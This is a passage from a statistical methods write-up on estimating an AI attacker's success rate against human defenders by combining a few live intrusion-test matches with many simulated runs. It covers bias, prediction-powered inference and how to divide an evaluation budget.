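Oberst and colleagues explain why better weighting cannot remove this difficulty. Suppose someone replaced the simulated average with an arbitrary number unrelated to the attacker. A method that improved on the live average whatever the bias would still improve on it here, even though the number contains no information about the attacker. A result by the statistician Charles Stein shows that this is impossible for normally distributed data. If the live and simulated averages are independent, the bias is also at least as hard to estimate as the live success rate, because the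 error in the live average affects both estimates.

Every adaptive method therefore gains accuracy at low bias but loses it at some higher bias. Oberst and colleagues plotted this tradeoff for several methods, using 1,000 observations from each source and equal variances. Their plug-in weight did better than the unbiased estimate until the bias reached about two of the unbiased estimate's standard errors. Most of the methods did worst at three to five standard errors, where the bias was harmful but still hard to detect. At larger biases, which were easy to detect, most of them returned to the unbiased estimate. Chen and colleagues' method did not, because it always leaves part of the bias uncorrected.

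An evaluator with thousands of simulated runs can tolerate less bias. When the simulated variance is close to zero, the plug-in weight gives a lower mean squared error than the live matches alone only if the bias is below about 1.5 standard errors, or 0.21 with 12 matches. It roughly halves the error when there is no bias and raises it by about a quarter at worst, when the bias is near 2.75 standard errors. These figures assume normally distributed averages, which is only roughly true for 12 win-or-lose matches. Oberst and colleagues also proved that, whatever the bias, the mean squared error never exceeds 2.25 times that of the unbiased estimate if the two estimates are independent and their variances are known.

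Chen and colleagues tested adaptive methods in simulations with a larger unbiased sample, about 250 trial patients, alongside 10,000 patient records. They compared each method with an ideal one that knew the bias. Using the trial alone gave up to 32 times the ideal method's mean squared error when the records had little bias, and using the records alone gave up to 31 times when they had a lot. The adaptive method never exceeded 4.5 times. It therefore avoided the largest errors of using either source alone, but with large biases, using the trial alone would still have done two to three times better.

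In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026) summarise this line of work, noting that such methods perform poorly when the bias is comparable to 1/√n. The standard error shrinks at the same rate, so the range of problematic biases moves toward zero as matches accumulate but does not disappear. A simulated defender good enough to be worth using will often have a bias in or near that range.

Confidence intervals are harder to improve than estimates. Chen and colleagues proved that an interval has to be about as wide as the largest bias it allows for, up to roughly the width of the live-only interval, even if the actual bias is zero. The evaluator can shorten the interval only by assuming, from outside knowledge, a limit on the bias. One valid method widens the interval around the pooled estimate by that limit on each side.

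In the running example, an assumed limit of 0.05 gives an interval of about 0.50 to 0.72, and a limit of 0.10 gives about 0.45 to 0.77. A limit of 0.20 gives about 0.35 to 0.87, which is slightly wider than the interval from the live matches alone. An evaluator who cannot justify a limit well below 0.14 should publish the live-only interval.

### Constant and varying bias

A single bias figure can hide large differences between scenarios. Li and Ignatiadis (2025) note in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* that an average of predictions can be almost exactly right even when the individual predictions are poor, if their errors cancel. They also consider many related estimates at once, where the same predictor can have a different bias for each one.

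If the software is easier to beat by 0.17 in every scenario, the evaluator can estimate that gap from any convenient set of matched pairs and subtract it everywhere. Suppose instead that half the scenarios use busy networks and half use quiet ones. On busy networks, false alerts overwhelm the software and make it easier to beat by 0.40, while on quiet networks it is harder to beat by 0.06. The software is still easier to beat by 0.17 on average. Matched pairs drawn at random from the whole population still give an unbiased estimate of that average, but the variation makes the estimate less precise.

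The correction fails once the mix of scenarios changes. In a population with 80% busy networks, the average gap is −0.31, so a correction of −0.17 leaves a bias of 0.14, as large as the break-even limit for 12 matches. If the evaluator had held all the live matches on quiet networks because they were easier to arrange, the correction would have raised the simulated average by 0.06, when the right correction for the original population was a reduction of 0.17.

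We can't tell from the running example whether the gap is constant or varies. In one scenario, the attacker won 80% of the simulated runs and lost the live match, a gap of −0.8. If the gap were a constant −0.17, the attacker would have a 63% chance of winning a live match in that scenario and would still lose 37% of the time. To measure how much the gap varies, the evaluator would need several live matches in the same scenario, each against a different team.

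## Matching live and simulated trials and dividing the budget

The gap between simulated and live results can vary between scenarios, so a correction based on matched pairs is unbiased only if the evaluator picks the live scenarios fairly and runs both kinds of trial under the same conditions. The benefit of adding simulated runs then depends on how strongly their results correlate with the live ones. The maximum possible correlation is fairly low when each live match ends in a simple win or loss.

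### Drawing the live scenarios

Before any results come in, the evaluator lists the scenarios, either the whole population or a random sample from it. Every listed scenario gets simulated runs, and the evaluator picks at random which ones also get a live match.

The scenarios should differ in ways that affect the outcome. Before each episode on ADS-24, Nyberg and colleagues randomly chose Lore's configuration, whether to include simulated users, and which of three machines to remove. Lore's configuration affected the defenders' costs most, while removing machines made no significant difference to any defender. Using 60 scenarios that differed only in those machines would therefore be close to repeating one scenario 60 times.

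Picking the live scenarios by hand can bias the result even if every pair is perfectly matched. Suppose 40 of the 60 scenarios are short attacks and 20 are long, and human teams do better in the long ones because they have time to investigate. The true rates (invented, like the running example) are as follows.

| Scenarios | Number | Simulated rate | Live rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 40 | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
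| Long | 20 | 0.40 | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| All | 60 | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.15 |

If the evaluator holds all 12 live matches in short scenarios because each fits into an afternoon, the live average will be about 0.60, which is 15 percentage points too high. Adding the gap of −0.10 from those matches to the simulated average of 0.60 gives 0.50, which is still 5 points too high. A random draw would include 8 short and 4 long scenarios on average, with an average gap of −0.15, which gives the correct figure of 0.45. The evaluator can also fix the numbers at 8 and 4 in advance and draw at random within each group, which prevents an unbalanced mix.

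This problem is likely, because there is no reason to expect human and software defenders to find the same scenarios hard. If a drawn scenario proves impractical, the evaluator should replace it with another random draw from the same group and report the change.

### Assigning the teams

Several matches against one team are not independent. A strong team tends to win most of its matches, and any team learns the attacker's habits as it goes. Suppose that two results against the same team have a correlation of 0.3. Playing m matches against each team then multiplies the variance of the live average by

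1 + 0.3 × (m − 1).

With four matches against each of three teams, the multiplier is 1.9, so the 12 matches carry about as much information as 6 independent ones. If all 12 are against a single team, the multiplier is 4.3, and they carry less information than 3 independent matches. The evaluator could not detect this loss of information from the data, because results from one team can't show how much teams differ.

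The running example avoids the problem by using a different team for each match. The evaluator should also assign teams to scenarios at random. Otherwise the organisers may give the hardest scenarios to the strongest teams, and the results will mix the effects of scenario difficulty and team strength.

### Keeping the conditions the same

Both trials in a pair should begin from the same snapshot, a saved copy of the state of every machine. Nyberg and colleagues restored a snapshot before each episode, then waited half an hour for the network to settle. A live match needs the same wait, or the human team will defend a network that behaves differently from the one the software defended.

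The attacker should have the same model version, instructions, tools, time limit and token budget (the amount of text it may read and write) in live and simulated trials. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes runs on The Last Ones with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. If a live match ended after eight hours, with 30 million tokens used, but the simulated runs continued to 100 million, the evaluator could not tell how much of the difference in results came from the extra 70 million tokens and how much came from the difference between human and software defenders.

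The evaluator also needs a rule for when the attacker stalls. The agents that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested sometimes stopped to wait for instructions during long sessions, in experiments meant to run without human help. With a team of analysts waiting, the organisers of a live match will be tempted to tell the attacker to continue. They can do so only if the attacker in the simulated runs is also told to continue when it stalls.

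### The ceiling on correlation

If the scenarios drawn for live matches happen to be easier than the rest, the simulated results will tend to show it, and the evaluator can adjust for the difference. Prediction-powered inference makes this adjustment. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, who combined simulation with real tests of self-driving cars and walking robots, give the variance of the estimate when the adjustment has the best possible weight:

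variance = (σ²/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(n + k)).

Here σ² is the variance of the live results, ρ is the correlation, n is the number of matched pairs and k is the number of scenarios with only simulated runs. When k is much larger than n, the adjustment removes a fraction ρ² of the variance.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) turns this into a rule of thumb that the number of costly measurements needed for a given precision falls by a fraction of about ρ². At a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between simulated and live results, the number of live matches needed for an interval of plus or minus five percentage points falls from about 370 to about 280.

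A win-or-lose result limits the correlation, however good the simulator is. Let p be the attacker's chance of beating a human team in a given scenario, averaged over teams, and let p̄ be the average of p over all scenarios. Live results vary because some scenarios are harder, which contributes Var(p), the variance of p between scenarios, and because chance decides each match, which contributes the average of p(1 − p). These add up to p̄(1 − p̄).

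A perfect simulator would report p for every scenario. It would account for all the variation in difficulty, but it could not predict how chance will decide a single match. The correlation therefore cannot exceed

√( Var(p) / [p̄(1 − p̄)] ).

Suppose the attacker wins 40% of live matches on average and p has a standard deviation of 0.25 between scenarios. Var(p) is then 0.0625 and p̄(1 − p̄) is 0.24, so the ceiling is √0.26, or about 0.51. Even a perfect simulator would lower the variance by only 26%, so 12 live matches combined with it would give about the same precision as 16 live matches alone.

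The ceiling depends heavily on how much the scenarios differ. With a standard deviation of 0.10, the ceiling falls to 0.20, and the simulator can remove only 4% of the variance. With a standard deviation of 0.40, when the attacker nearly always wins some scenarios and nearly always loses others, the ceiling rises to 0.82, and the simulator can remove up to 67%.

In the running example, the observed correlation of 0.59 looks too high. The simulated shares have a standard deviation of 0.23, and if the live chances vary as much, the highest correlation to expect is about 0.47. Either the live chances vary more than the simulated ones, or the 12 matches happened to agree unusually well with the software. The second explanation is quite plausible with so few pairs.

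Luo and colleagues raise the correlation by training a function to predict the real result from the simulated one and from features of the scenario. Pairs used to train the function cannot also be used in the estimate, so an evaluator who trained on 6 of 12 pairs would double the variance from the live matches. To offset this, the function would have to raise a correlation of 0.5 to about 0.79, well above the ceiling of 0.51. With so few matches, the approach makes sense only if the training data come from elsewhere, such as earlier tests of similar attackers.

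### Averaging the simulated runs

Chance also affects simulated runs, but the evaluator can average it out by repeating each run. The next table uses the same figures as before (an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.25) and assumes that in each scenario the software defender is exactly as hard to beat as human defenders. The last column assumes many more simulated scenarios than live matches.

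| Simulated runs per scenario | Correlation with one live match | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 7% |
| 5 | 0.41 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.45 | 20% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 25% |
| Unlimited | 0.51 | 26% |

Most of the gain comes from the first 10 runs. Real software defenders will do worse than this because their results also misrepresent which scenarios are hard for an attacker facing people, and adding runs doesn't correct that error.

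Robot researchers average simulated runs for the same reason. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) ran 20 simulations from slightly shifted positions for each real starting position. They also used the same random seed in simulated and real trials. Sharing a seed would probably help less in an intrusion test, because the attacker's path changes as soon as the simulated and human defenders act differently.

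An evaluator with a fixed number of simulated runs can spread them over more scenarios or repeat them within fewer. With 12 live matches and 3,000 simulated runs, doing 50 runs in each of 60 scenarios lowers the variance by about 20%, 20 runs in each of 150 scenarios lowers it by 21%, and 10 runs in each of 300 lowers it by 19%. These differences hardly matter, so the choice within this range will usually depend on how much work it takes to build new scenarios. Doing one run in each of 3,000 scenarios lowers the variance by only 7%. Doing 250 runs in each of the 12 live scenarios doesn't lower it at all, because the evaluator learns nothing about other scenarios.

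### Graded scores

A graded score can raise the ceiling because each match then provides more information. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* groups the 32 steps of The Last Ones into 9 milestones and scores each run by the milestones reached. Two attackers that both fail to take the final data can therefore get different scores.

Suppose the average share of steps completed varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.25, as the win chance did above, and repeated matches in one scenario vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.20. A win-or-lose result with the same spread between scenarios has a standard deviation of about 0.42 within them. Using the share of steps completed therefore gives a ceiling of √(0.0625/(0.0625 + 0.04)), or 0.78, and raises the possible reduction in variance from 26% to 61%.

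The ceiling rises only if the evaluator grades the live matches. Grading the simulated runs alone reduces the number needed to get near the ceiling but doesn't raise it, because the live result still depends as much on chance.

A graded score also measures something different from the success rate. An attacker that human defenders always stop at step 30 of 32 completes 94% of the steps but never reaches its goal. Time to goal has a similar difficulty, because a failed attack has no finishing time and the evaluator has to decide what to record for it. The evaluator can publish a graded score alongside the live success rate, but estimating the score precisely does not make the estimate of the success rate precise.

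### Dividing the budget

Engineers face the same budget problem when they combine a slow, accurate computer model with a fast, rough one. In *Optimal Model Management for Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimation*, Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger (2016) showed how to divide a fixed budget between such models to get the lowest variance.

Let a live match cost L and let a batch of simulated runs in one scenario cost S. For each live match, the evaluator simulates r scenarios, including the one used for the match. With n live matches, the total cost is n(L + rS). Luo and colleagues' formula gives a variance of (σ²/n)(1 − ρ² + ρ²/r). Multiplying the two removes n, so the best r for any budget is the one that minimises

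(L + rS) × (1 − ρ² + ρ²/r).

Simulating more scenarios raises the first factor and lowers the second. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives the best ratio:

r = √( (L/S) × ρ²/(1 − ρ²) ).

At that ratio, the variance is (√(1 − ρ²) + ρ√(S/L))² times the variance from spending the whole budget on live matches.

| Correlation | Best ratio if L/S = 200 | Change in variance | Best ratio if L/S = 20 | Change in variance |
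|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 to 1 | −5% | 1.4 to 1 | +4% |
| 0.5 | 8 to 1 | −19% | 2.6 to 1 | −4% |
| 0.8 | 19 to 1 | −57% | 6 to 1 | −39% |

With a cost ratio of 200 and a correlation of 0.5, an evaluator who could afford 12 live matches would run 11 and simulate about 90 scenarios. The exact ratio of simulated scenarios to live matches is not critical. Simulating 5 scenarios for each live match, as in the running example, still lowers the variance by 18%, and simulating 20 lowers it by 16%. The formula assumes there are always more scenarios to simulate. If the population contains only 60, the evaluator should simulate them all and spend the rest of the budget on live matches.

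Simulation can waste money when the runs are expensive. At a correlation of 0.5, it pays only if a live match costs at least 14 times as much as a batch of simulated runs. Suppose a live match costs $20,000 and each simulated run costs $85, AISI's figure for two of Anthropic's models on The Last Ones. A batch of 50 runs then costs $4,250, so the cost ratio is below 5, and even the best division of the budget gives about 20% more variance than live matches alone. With batches of 10 runs, the variance is instead about 3% lower than with live matches alone, but the price of a language-model defender could easily cancel that gain.

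Evaluators often have several simulated defenders to choose from, and the most realistic one is not always the best value. Suppose a language-model defender has a correlation of 0.5 with live results and costs one-twentieth as much as a live match, while a script has a correlation of 0.4 and costs one two-thousandth as much. The formula gives a 4% reduction in variance with the language model and 14% with the script. For both together, the multi-model version of the formula gives only 11%, because the language model adds too little information for its cost. Peherstorfer and colleagues therefore check every combination and keep the one with the lowest variance.

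*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) solves a more general version of the problem, in which the evaluator can observe any subset of the measurements together. In the paper's tests on language-model evaluation, the method relied on the cheaper automated raters when the budget was small and added better, more expensive ones as the budget grew.

### What a pilot can establish

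To apply the budget rule, the evaluator needs the cost of each kind of trial and the correlation between their results. A few runs are enough to estimate the costs, but estimating the correlation requires matched pairs, and a small pilot estimates it badly. With the 12 pairs in the running example, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.03 to 0.87. At a cost ratio of 200, the best plan across that interval could be anything from no simulation to 25 simulated scenarios per live match. For an estimated correlation of 0.5, the interval would be about 0.26 to 0.68 with 50 pairs and about 0.39 to 0.60 with 200 pairs.

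Peherstorfer and colleagues say that a small pilot is usually enough, because small errors in the estimated correlation change the best division of the budget only slightly. But their test, on a model of a bending plate, used a pilot of 100 samples and faster models whose correlations with the accurate one were above 0.997. Correlations that high can be estimated far more precisely than an evaluator can estimate the correlation between simulated and live results from a dozen live matches.

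The cost ratio matters more than the pilot's precision. At a ratio of 200, simulating 8 scenarios per live match is a safe choice. If the correlation is zero, the variance rises by only 4%, and if it is 0.8, the variance falls by 54%, compared with a best possible reduction of 57%. At a cost ratio of 20, simulating 2.6 scenarios per live match, which suits a correlation of 0.5, would raise the variance by 13% if the true correlation were zero. These figures assume that the evaluator gives the simulated results the right weight in the estimate, and that weight is also hard to determine from a few pairs.

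The pilot matches can still count toward the final result. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) combined cheap automated ratings with more accurate, expensive ones in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*. When they had no earlier data to plan from, they got expensive ratings for the first 200 cases and used these to set the plan. They then averaged the pilot estimate with the later one, giving more weight to the more precise of the two. Most evaluators could not hold 200 live matches in total, so they will have to plan from a cautious guess or from data on earlier attackers.

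### Choosing live matches actively

A random draw gives every scenario the same chance of a live match. Angelopoulos and colleagues also derived an active version, which would give more live matches to scenarios where the simulated result is likely to be wrong. The optimal probability of selecting a scenario, capped at 1, is proportional to the square root of the simulated result's expected squared error for that scenario.

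Suppose that, of 60 scenarios, the attacker wins about half the simulated runs in 20 close ones and about 7% or 93% in 40 lopsided ones. If the simulated shares were accurate, the root-mean-square gap between the live result and the simulated share would be about twice as large in the close scenarios. The evaluator could therefore give each close scenario a 30% chance of a live match and each lopsided one a 15% chance, for an average of 12 matches. To keep the estimate unbiased, the evaluator divides each observed gap by the scenario's chance of selection, so a gap from a close scenario counts for 3.3 scenarios and one from a lopsided scenario counts for 6.7.

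Active selection helps only a little when results are win-or-lose. If the chances of winning follow a beta distribution (a common model for probabilities) with an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and the simulator is accurate, active selection lowers the variance by only about 6% compared with a random draw of the same size. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that high accuracy and uneven errors are hard to combine in yes-or-no data, because a good predictor has few errors to target and a uniformly bad one gives no reason to prefer one case over another.

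Their experiments on real data show the same limit. To estimate how often people would prefer GPT-4 to Claude 2.1, they used a small model as the cheap rater and a larger model in place of the expensive one. The active method reached a typical error of 0.05 with about 40% of the budget that the expensive ratings alone would have needed. But most of that saving came from using the cheap ratings at all, and active selection added little. The same was true on a question-answering data set with human labels. Active selection helped more on a version of the first data set that kept only the cases with the highest and lowest predicted uncertainty. There, and in many other cases, a method given the true errors in advance would have done considerably better.

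An evaluator is less able to predict the errors, because the attacker's share of simulated wins reflects how hard the attack was for the software to stop, and people may have difficulty with different attacks. If the attacker wins all 50 simulated runs in a scenario, the predicted error is zero and the scenario would never get a live match, even if human teams could easily stop the attack. The evaluator can prevent this by giving every scenario a minimum chance of a live match, such as 5%. But one unexpected attacker loss in a scenario with that minimum chance would then count for 20 scenarios, and in a list of 60 it would lower the estimated success rate by 33 percentage points.

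Selecting each scenario separately also makes the number of live matches vary by chance, which is awkward for an evaluator who has already booked 12 teams. Randomly drawing exactly 12 scenarios, with a fixed number from each broad type, avoids both problems and loses little precision.

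## Correcting the simulated average with prediction-powered inference

In the running example, the simulated average is precise but may be too high, and the 12 matched pairs give a rough measure of the error. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) adds the average gap in the matched pairs to the simulated average.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientists who have a few careful measurements and a machine-learning model that can predict many more. In an example from Badithela and colleagues, people sort a small number of galaxy images into spiral and not spiral, and a computer vision model sorts the rest. In an intrusion test, the live match serves as the careful measurement and the attacker's share of simulated wins as the prediction.

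### The estimate and why it is unbiased

Let Y be the live result in a scenario, 1 for an attacker win and 0 for a loss, and let f be the share of simulated runs that the attacker won there. The evaluator has n matched pairs and k further scenarios with simulated runs only. The PPI estimate is

(average of f over the k scenarios) + (average of Y − f over the n pairs).

Write E for the average over the whole population. If the evaluator draws both sets of scenarios at random from that population, the two parts have these expected values:

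simulated average: E(f)

average gap: E(Y − f) = E(Y) − E(f)

The simulated average has expected value E(f), and the correction from live matches has expected value E(Y) − E(f). Adding them cancels E(f) and leaves E(Y), the live success rate, so the estimate is unbiased however badly the software imitates people. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) makes the same argument for surveys that combine a few real respondents with a model's predictions for many others.

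Suppose a fault let the attacker win 90% of the simulated runs in every scenario. The average gap would be 0.417 − 0.9, or −0.483, and adding it to 0.9 would give 0.417, the live-only estimate. The simulator would neither improve nor worsen the estimate. A simulator that produced random shares would leave the estimate unbiased but make it less precise. With the same spread of shares as in the running example, the standard error would rise from 0.149 to 0.167.

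### The running example

The next table shows the calculation. The standard error uses the formula from Angelopoulos and colleagues and assumes that the simulated shares vary as much in the 48 other scenarios as in the 12 matched ones.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated average, 48 scenarios without a live match | From the data | 0.620 |
| Average gap, 12 pairs | (5 − 7.0)/12 | −0.167 |
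| PPI estimate | 0.620 − 0.167 | 0.453 |
| Variance of the gaps | 1.947/11 | 0.177 |
| Variance of the simulated shares | 0.597/11 | 0.054 |
| Standard error | √(0.177/12 + 0.054/48) | 0.126 |

The standard error falls from 0.149 to 0.126 because the gaps have a lower variance (0.177) than the live results (0.265). Subtracting the simulated share removes some of the variation due to scenario difficulty.

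The effective sample size is the number of live matches that would give the same precision without the simulated runs. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes the same measure, counted in people, for experiments that add language-model answers to human ones. Here the effective sample size is 12 × (0.149/0.126)², or just under 17, so the simulated runs add as much precision as between four and five extra live matches would.

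The textbook 95% PPI interval runs from 0.21 to 0.70, while the same formula gives 0.13 to 0.71 for the live matches alone. Neither interval is reliable with 12 matches, and the PPI interval is no narrower than the Wilson interval of 0.19 to 0.68.

It may seem odd that the estimate goes up, from 0.417 to 0.453, when the software was the easier opponent. The reason is clearer if we rearrange the sum:

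0.417 + (0.620 − 0.583) = 0.453.

In simulation, the attacker won 58% of its runs in the 12 scenarios drawn for live matches and 62% in the other 48. The drawn scenarios therefore seem to have been slightly harder for the attacker, and PPI raises the live average to correct for this. The adjustment is only a quarter of the standard error of the live-only average, but another draw could have been much less representative.

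PPI uses the simulated runs only to tell which scenarios are harder and by how much, so the overall level of the simulated shares doesn't affect the estimate. If every simulated share were 0.1 higher, the average gap would be −0.267 and the estimate would still be 0.453. The pooled estimate would rise by almost 0.1, because pooling the trials keeps the overall level.

### Older versions of the method

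Survey statisticians have used this estimator since the 1970s. A census or an administrative register gives them a rough figure for everyone, and a small sample gives them the accurate figure for a few people. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that PPI for an average is algebraically identical to the difference estimator Cassel and colleagues published in 1976. Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge this history in their original paper.

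The newer work mainly extends the idea to other quantities. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), survey research concentrates on averages and totals, while most PPI papers also cover regression coefficients and similar quantities. An evaluator who wants only a success rate can therefore use the older version, along with survey statisticians' methods for dividing a sample between groups and checking the errors.

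The appropriate standard error in the running example is 0.126, because the live success rate is an average over all the teams and scenarios in a wider population. If the 60 scenarios were the entire population, survey statisticians would multiply the variance by 1 − 12/60, because a sample that covers a fifth of the population leaves less unknown. This would lower the standard error to 0.109. But the survey formula treats each scenario's result as fixed, and a second match in the same scenario against another team could end differently. The smaller figure is therefore the standard error for the share of the 60 scenarios the attacker would win if each were played once. Mozer warns in general that an interval for one of these targets may not cover the other at the stated rate.

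*Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) points out that PPI is also an example of a control variate, a standard way to reduce noise in computer simulation. The analyst finds a second quantity that tends to rise and fall with the one being measured, and whose true average is known or easy to estimate accurately. If the second quantity is too low in the sample, the first probably is too, so the analyst adjusts it upward. Here, the second quantity is the simulated share.

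### Choosing how much weight to give the simulation

The original method always applies the full adjustment. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, multiply it by a tuning weight, λ:

estimate = live average + λ × (simulated average over the k scenarios − simulated average over the n pairs).

A weight of 0 gives the live-only estimate and a weight of 1 gives the original PPI. Any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, because the two simulated averages have the same expected value and their difference averages zero. The weight with the lowest variance is

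λ = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/k) × Var(f)].

Cov(Y, f) is the covariance, which measures how much the live and simulated results move together. For each pair, the evaluator subtracts the live average from the live result and the simulated average from the simulated result, then multiplies the two differences. The covariance is the sum of these products divided by n − 1. In the running example it is 0.0712, so λ is 0.0712/(1.25 × 0.0542), or about 1.05. The estimate becomes 0.455, and the standard error is still 0.126.

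A weight above 1 means differences between scenarios appear larger in the live results than in the simulated ones. In the matched pairs, a scenario with a simulated share 10 points higher had a live win rate about 13 points higher on average, which suggests a weight of 1.31. Dividing by 1.25 accounts for the uncertainty in an average over 48 scenarios and lowers the weight to 1.05.

Badithela and colleagues describe a version of PPI that averages the simulated results over all the scenarios, including the matched ones. In the running example, this gives 0.613 − 0.167 = 0.446, the same as a weight of 0.8 in the formula above. With the best weight, both versions give 0.455, so the choice matters only if the evaluator doesn't tune the weight.

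The weight can also be negative. Suppose a script defends busy networks well and quiet ones badly, while human teams do the reverse. The simulated shares would be high where the live results are low, and a negative weight would turn them into useful predictions. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) make this point about automatic scores for machine translation in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, and add that automatic and human scores need not share a scale. An evaluator could therefore predict live wins from the average number of attack steps completed in simulation, with λ converting steps into a win rate.

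Giving the simulation full weight beats ignoring it only if the best weight is above 0.5. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic tested this on artificial data, making predictions by adding noise to the true outcomes. By the formula, when the noise varied as much as the outcomes, weights of 0 and 1 should be equally good, and the best weight, 0.5, should halve the variance. When the noise had twice the standard deviation of the outcomes, full weight should quadruple the variance compared with using no predictions, while the best weight, 0.2, should reduce it by a fifth. In their experiments, the tuned method was essentially never worse than a fixed weight of 0 or 1.

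That result applies to large samples. The evaluator has to estimate λ from the same matched pairs, which adds error when there are only a few. Mani and colleagues quote a survey sampling textbook that says the exact variance of the tuned version cannot be calculated, so the standard variance formulas are approximations.

### The limit on what simulation can add

With the best weight, the variance follows Luo and colleagues' formula. However many scenarios the evaluator simulates, it cannot fall below

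(σ²/n) × (1 − ρ²).

Chance and the differences between human and software defenders still affect the n live matches. The table shows the limit for 12 live matches, using the live variance from the running example.

| Correlation ρ | Variance remaining | Standard error | Effective live matches, unlimited simulated scenarios | Effective live matches, 48 simulated-only scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
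| 0.3 | 91% | 0.142 | 13 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.129 | 16 | 15 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 0.106 | 24 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 0.065 | 63 | 34 |

At the observed correlation of 0.59, running an unlimited number of simulated-only scenarios instead of 48 would lower the standard error from 0.126 to 0.120. Extra scenarios reduce the standard error more when the correlation is high, because the simulated average then accounts for a larger share of the remaining uncertainty.

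Even the gain of four to five matches is probably optimistic, because the correlation is probably no higher than about 0.47. At that value, the simulated runs are worth fewer than three extra matches.

In their power analysis, Chen and colleagues show that no method can beat the 1 − ρ² limit in large samples if the live result and the prediction are both yes-or-no. The share of simulated runs the attacker wins can take many values, so a curve might predict the live results better than a straight line. For example, the attacker might beat people only in scenarios where it wins more than 70% of simulated runs. But 12 pairs are far too few to establish the curve's shape.

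Badithela and colleagues got a gain of about this size with robot arms. Adding simulated trials let them reach similar bounds on performance with 20–25% fewer real trials. By the large-sample rule, that reduction corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.45 to 0.5, although they used a more cautious type of interval. They also report a case in which simulation and reality differed too much for the simulated trials to help.

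Poker researchers, who face a similar shortage of human opponents, have saved much more with a control variate. According to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026), testing the poker program Libratus took four professionals 20 days, with a prize pool of $200,000. The method in *AIVAT* (2016) cuts the standard deviation of poker results to about a third, so researchers need only about a tenth as many games. An evaluator would need a correlation of about 0.95 to get the same saving from PPI.

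AIVAT does so well because it corrects for luck within each game. The researchers know the odds of every card and the program's own strategy, so they can estimate how much each deal or decision helped the program and subtract that from the result. PPI, as used here, corrects only for differences between scenarios. If an analyst happens to open the right log in time and the attacker loses the match, the simulated share for that scenario doesn't reflect that luck. An evaluator could in principle correct for some events within a match, but nobody has published the odds of an analyst noticing an alert, whereas the odds of each card are known.

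### Conditions for an unbiased estimate

PPI makes no assumption about the quality of the simulator, but it requires the live and simulated scenarios to come from the same population. Choosing the live matches at random from the list of simulated scenarios guarantees this. Badithela and colleagues select their real trials this way, as does *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), another study of robot evaluation.

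The simulated-only scenarios can break this condition too. Suppose the evaluator replaces the 48 scenarios with 200 generated by a program, and the attacker wins 75% of the simulated runs because the generated networks are simpler. The PPI estimate becomes 0.75 − 0.167, or 0.583. The live matches are unchanged, but the estimate has risen by 13 percentage points because it now combines a simulated average for one population with a gap from another.

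The evaluator must also fix the simulator before seeing the live results. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume a prediction rule that is independent of the data, such as a model trained on other data. For an intrusion test, the evaluator has to fix the defender's model version, instructions, tools and alert filters, as well as the rules for discarding faulty runs. Choosing among several simulated defenders by how well each matches the live results also violates this assumption, even if the evaluator changes none of them.

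### Using live results to improve the simulated defender

An evaluator who has watched 12 human teams will want to use what they did to improve the simulated defender. Suppose the evaluator adds each team's successful moves and mistakes to the defender's instructions until its results match the humans' in all 12 scenarios. Suppose also that the other 48 scenarios are different enough that the defender's results there don't change.

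Every gap in the matched pairs is now zero, so the PPI estimate is the uncorrected simulated average, 0.620, and the standard error shrinks to √(0.054/48), or 0.034. The evaluator would report an interval of 0.55 to 0.69 with no sign that anything was wrong. The matched pairs no longer measure the simulator's error in the other scenarios, because the evaluator has removed the error only in the matched ones.

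Real adjustments would be less extreme, and some would cause no bias. If a lesson from the live matches lowers the attacker's simulated share by the same amount in all 60 scenarios, the change cancels out of the estimate. Bias comes from improvements that work better in the 12 matched scenarios than elsewhere. Lee and Kim (2026), in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference*, call using the same results for training and correction "double dipping", and warn that it lets chance features of the training data leak into the correction.

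The simplest remedy is to adjust the simulated defender with some of the live matches and estimate the gap from the rest, but that leaves fewer matches for the estimate. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) avoid this by using every match for both purposes, but never for both with the same copy of the predictor.

The evaluator could split the 12 matched pairs at random into four groups of three. For each group, the evaluator takes a fresh copy of the original defender, adjusts it using only the other nine live matches, and runs it in the three scenarios left out. This gives 12 gaps, each from a copy adjusted without that scenario's live result. All four copies also run in the 48 simulated-only scenarios, and the evaluator averages their results. The estimate is that average plus the average of the 12 gaps.

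The estimate is unbiased because a copy has no more information about its three left-out scenarios than about the other 48. Its expected share of attacker wins is therefore the same in both sets and cancels as before. The estimate remains unbiased even if the adjustments make the defender worse, although it would then be less precise.

Zrnic and Candès tested the method on deforestation in the Amazon, combining satellite images with field visits to a few hundred plots. Its intervals were narrower than those from the field visits alone or from PPI with some of the visits set aside for training. They were also more stable, because the result depended less on how the data were split. The smallest samples were 319 plots in that test and 100 observations in their tests on artificial data, so neither shows how the method would perform with 12 live matches.

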